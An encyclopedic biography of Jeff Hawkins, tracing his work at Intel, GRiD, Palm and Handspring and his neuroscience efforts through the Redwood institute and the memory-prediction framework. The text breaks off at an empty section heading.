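# Jeff Hawkins: a career from Palm and Handspring to Numenta and brain theory

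## Early jobs and the first attempts to study the brain, 1979–1991

Jeff Hawkins (born 1957) is an American engineer who designed handheld computers, including the PalmPilot and the Treo. These were pocket devices for calendar, contacts and notes that came before the smartphone. His other career, which he has long said he cares about more, has been trying to work out how the neocortex produces intelligence, from 2005 at the company Numenta and now with the nonprofit Thousand Brains Project.

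### The missing theory

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and it handles perception, language and planning. According to Cornell Alumni Magazine's *Always on His Mind*, the human neocortex would be roughly the size of a cloth dinner napkin if spread flat, about a foot and a half square and two millimetres thick. It takes up about 80 percent of the brain's volume. Its cells lie in six layers, with connections running both vertically and sideways. Anatomists divide the sheet into cortical columns, which are small vertical units that repeat many thousands of times with much the same circuitry.

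The areas of the cortical sheet that handle vision, hearing and touch look nearly identical under the microscope. In an interview with Mann (1999), *That's Not How My Brain Works*, Hawkins argued that one basic mechanism must therefore underlie all of the senses, and complained that neuroscientists knew about the uniformity but mostly ignored it. The uniformity matters for his later work because, if he is right, a single theory could cover the whole sheet.

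In September 1979, *Scientific American* devoted an issue to the brain. It included *Thinking about the Brain*, an essay by Francis Crick, who had discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson. Crick complained that the field had accumulated findings without "a broad framework of ideas" for interpreting them. In a passage that Brewminate reprints, he compared its condition to that of genetics and biochemistry before molecular biology. According to the magazine's summary of the essay, new laboratory techniques were needed as well as new ways of thinking. Hawkins, who had no laboratory, took up the call for new ways of thinking.

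Hawkins was 22 and had graduated from Cornell three months earlier with a degree in electrical engineering, a field he had drifted into. His father and brothers were engineering types, and his father had suggested that microelectronics looked interesting. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Jeff Hawkins* (2007), recorded by his long-time business partner Donna Dubinsky, he dated his love of neuroscience to the magazine issue containing Crick's essay. The interest was probably older, since at fifteen he had gone to the library for a good book on how the brain works and found none. Crick's essay may have mostly confirmed a suspicion he already had. But it also gave him a career plan, because the data existed, no one could explain them, and he thought the problem might be solved within a working lifetime.

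### Intel and MIT

By then Hawkins was working for Intel at its new campus in Hillsboro, Oregon, in the division that made single-board computers for industrial machinery. He debugged customers' problems and wrote a newsletter. After a year he moved to Intel's sales office in Boston, where his future wife was starting business school, and for two years he taught customers how to design systems around microprocessors.

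Hawkins first tried to change fields by writing to Gordon Moore, Intel's chairman, to ask the company to set up a group to study the brain. He wrote that the group could begin with one person, meaning himself, and would one day be a big business. Moore referred him to Ted Hoff, the designer of the first microprocessor, and Hawkins flew to California to make his case. Hoff knew a good deal about early neural networks, the simplified mathematical models of brain cells that researchers had tried to build in previous decades. He told Hawkins that no one would work out how brains function in their lifetimes, so Intel was not interested. tianpan.co's *On Intelligence, Chapter by Chapter* (2026) recounts that Hawkins conceded in print 25 years later that Hoff had been right. He was conceding the point about business and timing, and never accepted that the problem itself was out of reach.

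He tried Wang, then a large computer maker in the Boston area, without success. In 1981 he applied to MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, which refused him over a disagreement about how to build intelligent machines. Hawkins held that one had to understand brains first. The researchers there thought this was unnecessary, since they hoped to surpass the brain rather than copy it. Much of the field was then trying to write human knowledge down in a form that a program could use. Hawkins objected that this left out learning, because a brain starts out knowing almost nothing about the world and has to acquire that knowledge.

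Neither side could settle the question with evidence in 1981. MIT's position was reasonable, since engineers can build something that works without copying nature's version, and Hawkins had no results to counter it.

### GRiD Systems

Hawkins would have preferred to stay in Boston, but his future wife had a job interview in California, so he called his first manager from Intel to ask what work there was out west. The manager had just joined a start-up called GRiD Systems and offered him a job if he could arrive within two weeks. Hawkins took the job in 1982 and slept on the manager's living-room floor for a couple of months.

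GRiD was about to ship the Compass, generally considered the first laptop, with a screen that folded down over the keyboard. Hawkins joined in marketing to write training courses. To help the sales staff, he wrote a tool that could take control of the machine and run a demonstration by itself, opening one application after another and fetching material over the telephone line. He built it on a small kernel by a colleague, Tim Wiegman, and kept adding to it until it became a programming language, GRiDTask.

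GRiDTask was a high-level language, meaning that a few lines could do work that took many in an ordinary language of the time. GRiD sold most of its laptops in bulk to corporations that each wanted them for a particular job and needed their own software. GRiDTask let GRiD's people write simple programs of this kind very quickly, according to Geoff Walker, a colleague interviewed by Barnett in *Jeff Hawkins*. Customers began to build large applications in it too. Hawkins had already asked for a transfer to engineering, but the marketing department had refused to let him go. Once the company's sales depended on his language, the department had little choice. He moved to engineering and wrote a compiler for GRiDTask, a program that translates the language into instructions the processor can run.

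### The Berkeley thesis plan

Hawkins still wanted to study the brain. Stanford, his first preference, had only two graduate students in biophysics, both medically inclined. The University of California at Berkeley had a large biophysics programme but no theoretical neuroscience, so he decided to get in by way of the biology. He spent about a year preparing for the entrance examinations, resigned from GRiD and enrolled in 1986. (Mann's introduction puts the departure in 1985, but it also misdates the Cornell degree by three years. Barnett gives 1986, as do CIO Insight's *Emerging Tech* and Jerney (1994), in *A Conversation with Palm Computing’s Jeff Hawkins*.)

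The department wanted Hawkins to begin with courses such as biochemistry. He wanted to study neuroscience, and after some argument they settled on neuroanatomy. He then wrote a 60-page paper on what he hoped to do for his doctorate. It set out his first ideas about how the cortex works and argued that the problem could be solved. He gave it to Frank Werblin, chairman of the graduate group in neurobiology, who read it and passed it around the neuroscience faculty.

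According to Hawkins, Werblin told him that the plan was excellent but that Hawkins could not carry it out, because graduate students work in a professor's laboratory on the kind of problem the professor studies. No professor at Berkeley was doing this sort of theory, and Werblin knew of none elsewhere. The best he could suggest was a doctorate on a neighbouring subject, then a postdoctoral post, and then perhaps a professorship. Hawkins would probably not be free to choose his own problem as a postdoc, but he might be as a professor. Hawkins asked around and concluded that this route defeated its own purpose, because people spend ten years committing themselves to a different problem before they may choose their own.

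Cornell Alumni Magazine and Barnett both describe the proposal as rejected, though Barnett qualifies this with "essentially". The word fits the outcome but could suggest a verdict on the ideas, which neither account reports. Both give the same reason as Hawkins, that there was nobody to supervise him. Some caution is still needed, because Werblin's praise is known only through Hawkins, and Hawkins has not always put the supervision problem first. When Mann asked him in 1999 why he had quit, he began by saying that he hated academic culture, in which professors missed appointments with him and did not apologise. He also told Barnett that being a student again was painful after years in a responsible job.

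### The handwriting recogniser and the four-year plan

At first he went on leave instead of withdrawing, so he was still a student and could use the library. He drove up to Berkeley to read neuroscience papers, but took no classes and saw little of the faculty. He lived partly on consulting for GRiD, which had begged him not to leave completely.

In the summer of 1987 Hawkins went to an early conference on neural networks, where a company called Nestor demonstrated software that read handwriting. Nestor was asking a million dollars for it. Hawkins thought the price absurd and took it as a challenge. Jerney gives the best description of what Hawkins then wrote, having interviewed him in 1994, much closer to the events than the later accounts.

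The program was a pattern classifier that mapped each combination of features (measurable properties of the input) to a printed letter or digit. The method was not specific to handwriting. The arithmetic was trivial, so the program ran fast, and its stored dictionary took up about 5 kilobytes and did not grow with further training. When the program confused two characters, Hawkins could add another feature, and any feature that correlated at all with the right answer improved accuracy without slowing the program down. These were large advantages on the weak processors of the day. The program recognised its first characters in under a week, most of which Hawkins spent getting the digitiser (the tablet that senses the pen) to work. Making the program reliable took a year, with handwriting samples from several countries.

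Hawkins told Mann that the recogniser's classifier used some of the mathematics of autoassociative memories, which he had been studying. These are mathematical models of memory that return a whole stored pattern when given part of it. Barnett writes that the program was based on Hawkins's theories. Hawkins was more guarded with Jerney, calling it inspired by the theory but "not exactly based on it". That description is probably accurate, so the commercial success of the recogniser, which he later named PalmPrint, is no evidence for his ideas about the cortex.

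The program did give him something to sell. He had also never before seen a pen used to put data into a computer, and he began to think about a machine built around one. So he made a bargain with himself: he would go back into the computer industry for four years and then return to neuroscience. In that time he hoped that

- his own ideas about how to go about the research would mature;
- neuroscience would become more open to people who did only theory;
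- he would make enough of a name for himself to get a hearing;
- he would save enough money to pay for the research, since he was starting a family and earning very little.

The last two answer the Berkeley refusal rather directly. A man with his own money does not need a professor's laboratory.

A venture capitalist first sent Hawkins to GO Corporation, a new company of about six people that planned to build a pen computer to displace Microsoft's software. Hawkins already had a working recogniser and firm views on which customers would buy such a machine. GO's founders told him they had all the designers they needed and offered him a job as an evangelist, promoting the product to outside developers. He declined, told them their view of the market was unrealistic, and said he would go back to GRiD and compete with them.

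GRiD rehired Hawkins on terms that he admits were unusual for an employee. The company paid for the patent application on the recogniser, but Hawkins owned the patent, licensed the software to GRiD and collected royalties on each sale of a product he was in charge of building. He probably returned in early 1988, since GO was founded only in August 1987 and Jerney writes that Hawkins led GRiD's pen work for nearly four years before leaving to found Palm in January 1992.

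### The GRiDPad and GO

Hawkins argued to GRiD's management that a tablet with a pen would get around business people's resistance to keyboards. When shown a laptop in the 1980s, they tended to say that typing was their secretary's job. GRiD already had a sales force that dealt with companies whose staff worked away from a desk.

GRiD Systems announced the GRiDPad on 28 September 1989. It was the size of a clipboard, weighed 4.5 pounds, had a 10-inch screen and ran for four to eight hours on a charge. The company's *GRiD Introduces PC-Compatible Computer that Recognizes Printed Handwriting* (1989) lists the price as $2,370, or just under $3,000 with software. The GRiDPad had an ordinary low-power processor and ran MS-DOS, the standard operating system for personal computers. It was intended for employers whose workers filled in forms on their feet, such as delivery drivers, police officers,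 nurses, census takers and insurance adjusters. Workers filled in the forms on the screen with a pen.

Sales of the GRiDPad peaked at about $30 million a year, a figure Hawkins gave in Stanford eCorner's *Genesis of Palm Computing* (2002) and again in 2007. He called the product a success but not a runaway one. Linus, a Virginia company, had released a similar machine about six months earlier, but it quickly failed. The Computer History Museum's *The Pen is Mightier than the Keyboard?* credits the GRiDPad as the first tablet to succeed. Hawkins has also said that the GRiDPad was one of the main reasons Tandy, the owner of Radio Shack, bought GRiD. Pen Computing's *Jeff Hawkins* dates the purchase to around 1988, before the machine was on sale, so only the prospect of the GRiDPad could have influenced Tandy's decision.

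GO had much more money and, by most accounts, better software. It raised roughly $75 million and spent nearly four years on PenPoint, an operating system that treated the screen as a paper notebook and recognized pen gestures in every application. *BYTE* magazine named it the best operating system of 1992. It did not go on sale until April of that year, two and a half years after the GRiDPad. Pen-Based Computing reported that EO, which was formed from GO's hardware division, sold fewer than 10,000 tablets. AT&T bought both companies, and they closed in July 1994. Jerry Kaplan, GO's founder, later wrote that the company had produced "no meaningful sales" in seven years.

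Hawkins's explanation for GO's failure is that it treated the pen as the product. In his view, the pen was useful because it let designers leave out the keyboard and make a smaller machine. It was a poor way to enter text, so he tried to keep text entry to a minimum. Speaking from the audience at an industry conference, he contradicted one of GO's investors, saying there was no pen computing industry, only mobile computing, of which the pen was a part. Kaplan blamed timing instead, in an interview with the Los Angeles Times (1995), and there is a case for that too. Processors ran hot, batteries were heavy, and Microsoft announced a rival product and pressured the manufacturers GO needed. GRiD also had to contend with heavy batteries and Microsoft, but it had chosen a job that the hardware of 1989 could already do, for buyers it already knew. That market was big enough to support one product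 line at GRiD, but too small to have repaid what GO spent trying to replace the personal computer's operating system.

Hawkins designed the Convertible for customers who wanted a laptop one day and a tablet the next. Its screen swivelled on a hinge so that it could serve as both. Bill Gates praised it in a speech, but it sold badly. Laptop buyers compared it with other laptops and wanted a bigger disk, and it was too large to carry around as a tablet. Hawkins concluded that the two uses should not be combined in one machine, and that people who wanted a mobile computer wanted a smaller one.

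Meanwhile, his four years were running out, and he was due to return to neuroscience. By his own reckoning he had matured, made some money and acquired a modest reputation, though he did not claim that the field had opened up to theorists. He held off because of what a few GRiDPad customers had told him, unprompted. They liked being able to touch the screen and enter what they needed, and would use a really small version for themselves if he could make one for less than $500. According to Walker, he was sketching designs in response by mid-1990.

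## Palm, Handspring and the Treo, 1992–2007

Hawkins put off neuroscience for what he expected to be another four years. He did not think he could build a consumer product at GRiD, which sold to corporations, or at Tandy, whose managers wanted him to use their technology and their engineers in Texas. But he needed both companies' consent to take the handwriting software with him. He told the Computer History Museum that he got it by making Tandy a partner with the right to invest in his new company and to sell its product first. In his last week at GRiD, the company's head announced at a staff meeting that the deal was off, and Hawkins had to persuade people to agree to it again.

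Palm Computing began in January 1992 as a software company, at the suggestion of venture capitalists who had sought Hawkins out at industry conferences. They thought hardware was old-fashioned and operating systems were too hard to build. One of them, Bruce Dunlevie, had invested in an operating-system company called GeoWorks and suggested that Palm write applications for it. Hawkins assumed the investors knew best. He also did not want to run a company. In Stanford eCorner's *The History of Palm and the Part-time Entrepreneur* (2009), he recalled watching other founders lose their marriages and houses, and said his employment contract allowed him to take up neuroscience after four years.

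Six months later he hired Donna Dubinsky as chief executive. She had run the international business of Claris, Apple's software subsidiary, and then taken a year off in Paris. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Donna Dubinsky, Part 1 of 2* (2023), she describes looking for a founder who was strong on products and would leave the rest to her. Her old boss at Claris, who was by then running GO, wanted her there, but she found Hawkins's view of the pen more convincing than GO's.

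### The Zoomer

Palm's first product was the Zoomer, which Hawkins named after the second half of "consumer". Casio manufactured it, GeoWorks supplied the operating system, and Palm wrote the calendar, address book and handwriting recognition. Tandy was to sell it, and America Online and the software firm Intuit also had a say in it. Casio, Tandy and GeoWorks each regarded the Zoomer as its own product, so the companies argued over its features in large meetings that alternated between Japan and the United States, and nobody had the authority to make the final decision.

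Casio insisted on 80 hours of battery life from AAA cells. This required a weak processor, which made the Zoomer painfully slow to draw a screen or change applications. Casio also had a fixed sum in mind for all the software, so any extra royalty for Palm came out of GeoWorks's share. Dubinsky once had to fly to Japan to discuss cutting 50 cents from Palm's price, which was only seven or eight dollars a unit. Even with these savings, the Zoomer cost about $700, and it was too big for a pocket. Dubinsky remembers shipping about 10,000, of which perhaps 9,000 never sold, though she notes that *Piloting Palm*, a published history of the company, has a different figure.

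Hawkins concluded that a new kind of product needs one person who can make choices the others disagree with, even if some of them turn out to be wrong. But design by committee can't fully explain the Zoomer's failure. The committee was responsible for its worst flaw, the processor. Yet Apple designed the Newton, a handheld that came out at about the same time, without a consortium, and it was also too big, too expensive and a failure. The Newton's collapse also ended plans for a second Zoomer, because Palm's partners decided that nobody wanted handhelds. Dubinsky got the news by telephone while driving to a planning meeting at GeoWorks.

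### Synchronisation and Graffiti

Palm had expected to make its money from add-on software. Its first add-on, PalmConnect, copied data between the Zoomer and a PC. Other organisers could do this too, but when an appointment differed on the two machines, they stopped and prompted the user to choose a version. Hawkins made it a rule that PalmConnect would never do this. If a record had changed on only one machine since the last transfer, the program used the changed version. If it had changed on both, the program kept both versions and notified the user afterwards.

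The reviewer Walt Mossberg complained that buyers who had just spent $700 had to pay another $100 for synchronisation, which everyone needed. Hawkins realised that Mossberg was right, although the criticism destroyed Palm's business plan. Palm's next machine would include synchronisation.

The other add-on was Graffiti, a simplified pen alphabet that users had to learn. The rest of the industry judged handwriting software by how well it read the writing of people with no training in it. Hawkins had written handwriting software and thought this goal was impossible. Much of the trouble came from spaces, capitals, punctuation and word breaks, so Graffiti gave them their own strokes. A line from left to right made a space, and an upstroke before a letter made it a capital. On the later Pilot, users wrote every letter in the same box, one on top of another, so the software did not have to detect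 where one letter ended and the next began.

Most people told Hawkins that users would never learn a new way to write. He replied that people spend months learning to type because a keyboard works reliably once they have mastered it. Palm estimated that Graffiti took about 20 minutes to learn, and the Computer History Museum's *The PalmPilot* puts an expert's speed at 40 words a minute. Dubinsky adds that when a letter came out wrong, users could see that they had drawn it badly and correct themselves, so the errors no longer seemed arbitrary. People liked Graffiti, and Palm also adapted it for the Newton, but too few people owned handhelds for Palm to survive by selling software for them.

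### Designing the Pilot

Palm had 27 or 28 employees left, nearly all in software, and two or three million dollars. Hawkins and Dubinsky complained to Dunlevie, who asked what they would build if they could start again, and told them to build it.

That night, or possibly the next, Hawkins made a model out of hardwood covered with paper. He cut down a chopstick for the stylus and made a cradle with one button for synchronising. To keep the case thin, he put the Graffiti box beside the display area instead of under it. He took the model to meetings, wrote pretend notes on it and counted the steps each task would take. Rob Haitani, who designed the screens, printed mock-ups. The two of them glued these down and flipped through them to see whether the type was large enough and what each button should do.

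The Pilot had to fit in a shirt pocket, cost less than $300, respond instantly and synchronise with a PC at the press of a button. Palm based the price on advice from Tandy, which had said that $199 and $299 were the best prices for such a device, and that above $499 a buyer would want to consult a spouse. Palm barely made money at $299, so it also offered a model with more memory for $369, which cost little more to make. Dubinsky says that two-thirds of buyers chose the more expensive one.

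The designers judged the Pilot's speed against paper diaries. Hawkins credits Haitani with the idea of timing each task on both, which was a much harder test than beating the Zoomer. Hawkins had fought for a single button on the front of the machine, but Haitani persuaded him to have several, each of which turned the Pilot on and opened one application. The calendar button always opened today's date. Hawkins took this from paper diaries, where people tear off the corner of each page as the day passes so they can find the current page with a thumb. Microsoft's rival handhelds reopened the calendar at the last date viewed, which was seldom what the user wanted.

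Palm's engineers asked for a faster processor, but Hawkins refused because the GRiD Compass had run a more elaborate operating system well on an old 8-megahertz chip. The Pilot got its speed from single-tier memory. It kept everything in one memory and worked on it there, so it didn't have to copy files from a disk into working memory and back, as an ordinary computer does.

The Pilot's memory lost its contents if the batteries came loose. Palm once shipped Pilots with a software patch for a known fault, but customers kept encountering the fault and Palm could not understand why. Dubinsky explains in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Donna Dubinsky, Part 2 of 2* (2023) that the cause was a new sticker on the battery door warning people not to disconnect the batteries. The sticker pressed on springs that were already too weak, which disconnected the batteries and erased the patch.

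Owners of the Newton and the Zoomer told Palm that they had only wanted to keep their calendar and addresses and share them with a secretary. Hawkins believed them, although the industry had concluded from the Newton that the next handheld needed better handwriting recognition, more communications, expansion slots and a spreadsheet. He agreed that many of the extra features his staff proposed would be great, but rejected them because ten such features would make the machine big and expensive. Palm was also running out of money and had no time to experiment, which helped him keep the design simple.

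Palm even dropped printing from the Pilot. It had put a lot of work into drivers for the Zoomer, writing the software that each make of printer needs, but a Pilot owner could print from the PC. Dubinsky thinks the decisive idea was to make the handheld an accessory to the PC, so that Palm could leave out whatever the PC already did. She thinks people who credit Graffiti with the Pilot's success are wrong. Hawkins also plays down Graffiti. It was not among his four requirements, and about half the company would have preferred a keyboard.

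The Pilot depended on outsiders, since Palm had no hardware engineers. Hawkins brought in two consultants to design the electronics, one of them a former colleague from GRiD. Ed Colligan, the head of marketing, whom Dubinsky calls the third partner, used the Yellow Pages to find the firm that designed the case. Makers of laptop displays had no interest in a small monochrome screen, so Palm went to a supplier of pager screens, which were smaller still. Dubinsky persuaded the manufacturer Flextronics to put its own engineers to work before Palm could pay. She also approved half a million dollars for tooling the case before the parts fit inside it. Hawkins had five ideas for making them fit, and she thought one would probably work.

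### U.S. Robotics, 3Com and the Palm V

Palm had enough money to develop the Pilot but not to launch it. Dubinsky says she tried every venture capitalist in Silicon Valley, but investors had lost about a billion dollars on pen handhelds and were now excited about the internet. She also negotiated with Motorola and Compaq, and Compaq made its terms worse each time she was ready to sign. She approached U.S. Robotics, a modem maker, for an investment, but it offered to buy all of Palm instead, and did so in September 1995 for $44 million. U.S. Robotics managers then tried to move production to their own modem factory, and she had to appeal to the top of the company to stop them. She believed the move would have delayed the Pilot by at least six months.

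The Pilot went on sale in 1996. Colligan called it a "connected organizer" and avoided the word computer, because earlier handhelds had promised too much. Palm had forecast sales of 100,000 in the first year. For three or four months sales were flat, at perhaps 10,000 a month, and then they shot up as early buyers showed the Pilot to their colleagues. U.S. Robotics sold about a million in the first 18 months. (The Pilot pen company objected to the name, so the Pilot became the PalmPilot and its successors were simply Palms.)

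The most reliable figures are in Palm's *Amendment No. 6 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2000), the prospectus for its later initial public offering. Palm's financial years ended in May or June.

| Financial year | Revenue ($ million) | Net profit or loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.4 | −2.2 |
| 1996 (eleven months) | 7.1 | −3.1 |
| 1997 | 114.2 | −7.9 |
| 1998 | 272.1 | 4.2 |
| 1999 | 563.5 | 29.6 |

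Palm lost more money in 1997, when the Pilot was already a hit, than in either of the two previous years. This supports Dubinsky's view that the company needed an owner with money. By the end of 1999, Palm had sold more than 5.5 million devices. The prospectus also puts Palm's share of the world market at 68 percent in 1998, but this counts only pocket devices that used a pen and synchronised with a PC. That definition fits Palm's products so closely that it probably overstates the company's share.

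Hawkins considers the Palm V his most successful piece of design. Microsoft had far more programmers than Palm and was adding features to its handheld software every year, so Hawkins decided to compete on looks, with a thin metal case and a rechargeable battery. He allowed no new software features, over the marketing director's objections, so that reviewers would have nothing to compare with Microsoft's list and would have to write about the case. The Palm V cost $449, more than most of Palm's range, and sold very well.

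Hawkins had not wanted to build the Palm VII, which had a radio, but managers at U.S. Robotics told him that if he refused they would give the job to their modem division. The Palm VII used a pager network, which could not carry whole web pages, so it fetched small extracts. It took more than two years to develop. According to a 1999 3Com press release, it cost $599 and was on sale only around New York. Hawkins later called the Palm VII a mistake. RIM, the maker of the BlackBerry, had seen that the right use for such a network was email.

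### Handspring and the expansion slot

3Com, which made networking equipment, acquired Palm when it bought U.S. Robotics in June 1997. By then Hawkins was working part-time and spending the rest of his time on neuroscience. 3Com was in difficulty and told every division, including the fast-growing Palm, to cut its budget by 10 percent. Dubinsky asked for Palm to become a separate company. When Eric Benhamou, 3Com's chief executive, refused, she resigned for both herself and Hawkins, without asking him. He was angry, because nobody can start a company part-time. They agreed that he would work full-time for two years. In 2000 3Com took Palm public as a separate company.

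Hawkins and Dubinsky founded Handspring in mid-1998, and Colligan and Haitani joined them there. The company announced its first handheld, the Visor, on 14 September 1999 (Pen Computing Magazine, *Handspring Visor*, 2000). The Visor ran Palm's operating system under licence, came in bright colours and undercut Palm's prices. The Springboard slot on its back took modules such as a camera, a music player or a satellite-navigation receiver. Each module carried its own software, so it worked as soon as it was inserted, and TidBITS's *A Handheld Surprise* likened it to a Game Boy cartridge.

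Hawkins already wanted to put a phone into a handheld, but he thought it too risky for Handspring's first product. The Visor's Springboard slot let him postpone the decision. It also helped sell Visors because buyers expected to want modules, but they bought few, and smaller SD-type memory cards overtook the format. Hawkins says Springboard worked technically but refuses to call it a success.

Dubinsky says that Handspring took about 30 percent of Palm's volume within months. It would have done better, but its web shop lost orders and charged some customers several times just before Christmas. In the recession that followed in 2001, Palm had too much inventory and cut its prices, and Handspring eventually had to cut its own. Dubinsky had also just signed a lease on two new buildings. To get out of it, she prepared a bankruptcy filing, and the landlord settled on the day she was going to submit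 it. The settlement used up the money Handspring had raised by going public.

### The phone absorbs the handheld

Hawkins expected chips to keep getting cheaper. He also reasoned that a wireless network needs no wire to each house, so calls and data would cost next to nothing once the network's owner had paid for the equipment. If so, everyone would own a mobile phone. The phone business was already much bigger than the handheld one and would grow faster, so he concluded that handhelds would have to merge into phones.

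In their 2007 interview, Hawkins and Dubinsky dated this insight to early 1996 because both misremembered the year they founded Handspring. It probably dates from about 1998. Dubinsky praised Hawkins for seeing the trend years before everybody else. He doubted this, and he was right to, since Nokia had released a phone with a built-in organiser in 1996. That phone sold poorly, and Hawkins's contribution was to keep working on the idea afterwards.

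Handspring's first attempt at a phone, the VisorPhone, was a module for the Springboard slot, and it did not work well. The Treo combined phone and organiser in one case with a flip-up lid. By then RIM's pagers had changed Hawkins's mind about text entry. People kept telling him they had thought the tiny keyboard unusable until they tried it. The keyboard was faster and more accurate than Graffiti, which mattered little for entering an appointment but a great deal for writing email.

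Many of Hawkins's colleagues were afraid to abandon Graffiti, which had served them well. Shortly before the launch, Handspring decided to sell both the Treo 180, with a keyboard, and the Treo 180G, with Graffiti, and see which did better. Buyers overwhelmingly preferred the keyboard. Hawkins had expected this and did not mind. "I'm not Mr. Graffiti, you know," he told Dubinsky. He had always argued for Graffiti on the grounds that people will learn a tool if it then works reliably, and the small keyboard met that standard more easily.

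The first Treos got good reviews but sold modestly. The Treo 600, which was narrower and looked more like an ordinary phone, was Hawkins's first real success with a smartphone, but it came too late to keep Handspring independent. In October 2003 Handspring merged with Palm's hardware business. Handspring contributed less than a tenth of the combined revenue, but its shareholders received about 30 percent of the new company because Palm had no phones of its own and no relationships with the phone networks.

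Palm's operating system went to a separate company, PalmSource. Dubinsky blames both this split and the mobile networks for Palm's failure to become what Apple later became in smartphones. Sprint, for example, objected to a Handspring camera that could send a picture straight to another person, because its other phones could not do the same. She thinks the iPhone succeeded because Apple was strong enough to refuse such demands. She is not a neutral judge, and she also maintains that the Treo was the better product for years.

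### The Foleo

Hawkins's last product for Palm was the Foleo. He reasoned that a phone would one day do everything a PC could, but that its screen and keyboard would have to stay small enough for a pocket. Palm could therefore sell a large screen and a full-sized keyboard as an accessory to the phone. At first he wanted the applications to run on the Treo, but this was not yet technically possible, so the Foleo became a small computer itself, which switched on instantly and synchronised with the Treo over Bluetooth.

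In July 2007, before the planned launch, Hawkins told Dubinsky that the Foleo might fail but was a big idea. Palm cancelled it before it shipped. Dubinsky says the company was in trouble and could not afford to invest in it. She compares it to the iPad, but the iPad has no keyboard, and the keyboard was half the point of the Foleo. Hawkins's Convertible is a closer parallel, because once the Foleo had to run its own applications, buyers could compare it with ordinary laptops too.

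### Honours

The National Academy of Engineering elected Hawkins a member in 2003. On 29 January 2026 the Computer History Museum (2026) named Hawkins, Dubinsky and Colligan joint Fellows as "the Palm Team". Haitani presented the awards in April. According to the Computer History Museum's *2026 CHM Awards Ceremony* (2026), he said that Hawkins had taught him to see creativity as "an act of reduction". He also praised Dubinsky for guiding the staff through the precarious years and Colligan for his marketing. Colligan was glad that the award went to a team, in an industry that he thinks is increasingly obsessed with the lone genius.

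Hawkins said that entrepreneurs see the future coming and "help it arrive a little sooner and a little better". He also said that nobody had anticipated that, once people had constant access to information, some would choose to make it addictive, and that the world is only beginning to reckon with the problem. He still believes the devices' overall effect has been profoundly positive.

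## The Redwood institute, On Intelligence and the founding of Numenta, 2002–2015

Hawkins had allowed himself four years in the computer industry, but they became about sixteen. In April 2002 he founded the Redwood Neuroscience Institute (RNI), a private non-profit in Menlo Park, California, and from then on he divided his time between handheld computers and brain research.

### The Redwood Neuroscience Institute

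Hawkins explained his reasons in a 2003 TED talk, *How brain science will change computing*. Although 28,000 people had attended neuroscience's main conference that year, he argued that Crick's complaint of 1979 still held. Neuroscientists told him they needed more data, or another fifty years. He replied that they could not organise the data they already had, and that the neocortex, despite its 30 billion cells, was regular enough to be much simpler than it looked. He also thought biologists seldom made good theorists, so he preferred to work with physicists, engineers and mathematicians, who would then have to learn the anatomy.

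RNI had about ten scientists, and more than a hundred others visited over three years. The Strauss-Hawkins Trust, named for Hawkins and his wife, Janet Strauss, provided the money. Fritz Sommer, one of the staff, remembers guest speakers who began at two in the afternoon and were still talking at seven (Bannai and Chuang, 2025, *The Redwood Center gets its twentieth ring*).

The institute aimed to develop a theoretical framework for the cortex and the thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the cortex. The Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience's *History* lists ten accomplishments, of which only two, a book and a model of the cortex, are Hawkins's own, which suggests that the institute's research interests went well beyond his theory. Sommer and Kilian Koepsell, working with a laboratory in Los Angeles, found that cells in the thalamus time their signals to oscillations in the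 retina and so send the cortex a second stream of information. Bruno Olshausen and David Field of Cornell reviewed how much researchers understood about the first visual area of the cortex. Pentti Kanerva worked on codes that spread each item across a large number of units, an idea that Hawkins would later need.

In July 2005 Hawkins gave RNI to UC Berkeley, which had once told him it had nobody to supervise his thesis. The gift included an endowment, and most of the staff moved too. Olshausen directs the resulting Redwood Center, which now has six principal investigators and dozens of students and postdoctoral fellows. Hawkins did not go with them because by then he had a theory and wanted to build it.

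### The memory-prediction framework

Hawkins published the theory, which he called the memory-prediction framework, in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee. It begins with an objection to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it behaved like a person. Hawkins thought this emphasis on behaviour had misled everyone. A person sitting still and following a talk is being intelligent without doing anything. According to Hawkins, the listener's ability to predict what comes next, including the last word of an unfinished sentence, shows understanding.

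The theory explains this ability in five steps.

1. Every part of the neocortex runs the same algorithm, as Hawkins had long argued. Regions differ only in what they are connected to.
2. Each region stores sequences of patterns. People remember a song from one note to the next and can't recall all of it at once. The memory is autoassociative, so a fragment is enough to start the playback.
3. The regions form a hierarchy. When a region recognises a sequence it knows, it sends up a constant signal that stands for the whole sequence, a kind of name. The region above receives these names and learns sequences of them. Higher regions therefore deal with longer stretches of time and change more slowly.
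4. Predictions travel down. Once a higher region has recognised which sequence is under way, it signals to the regions below what they should receive next.
5. Surprise travels up. If the input matches the prediction, nothing more needs to happen. If it doesn't, the unexpected pattern goes to the next region, which tries to fit it into a sequence of its own.

Hawkins's favourite illustration was a familiar front door. Suppose someone moves the doorknob two inches while you are out. When you come home and reach for it, you notice at once that something is wrong, though it may take a second to work out what. You would also notice a heavier door, a new colour or a lever in place of the knob. A conventional program might check a list of the door's properties one by one. Hawkins thought it implausible that the brain works this way, since you would notice any of a thousand changes in the two seconds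 it takes to open the door.

In the framework, a high region that has recognised the sequence of coming home sends down a prediction that your hand is about to close on a knob. Lower regions turn this into a prediction of cold metal against particular parts of your palm at a particular moment. Your hand touches wood instead. No stored sequence in the lower regions fits, so the mismatch passes up until some region can explain it. If none can, it reaches the hippocampus, the structure that forms new memories. You stop and look at the door, and the next day the knob's new position surprises you less.

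The example is persuasive evidence that brains make many predictions without people noticing, but much weaker evidence for this particular mechanism, because any system that had a good model of the door and compared it with the senses would react in the same way. The book's appendix listed eleven testable predictions. Some were not very risky. For example, almost any theory in which the cortex predicts implies that some cells fire in anticipation of an event. Hawkins made a riskier prediction that certain cells in the upper layers would stay silent throughout a learned sequence and fire only when a prediction failed.

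The framework also leaves a gap between predicting and acting. *Generating Adaptive Behaviour within a Memory-Prediction Framework* describes it as a learning system with no objective except accurate modelling, but an animal also needs goals. In the TED talk, Hawkins attributed these to older parts of the brain. An alligator, which has no neocortex, can hunt, hide and feel fear. The mammalian neocortex sits on top of these older structures and feeds its predictions back to them, so a rat in a familiar maze behaves much as before but knows which way to turn.

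### What was new, and what was missing

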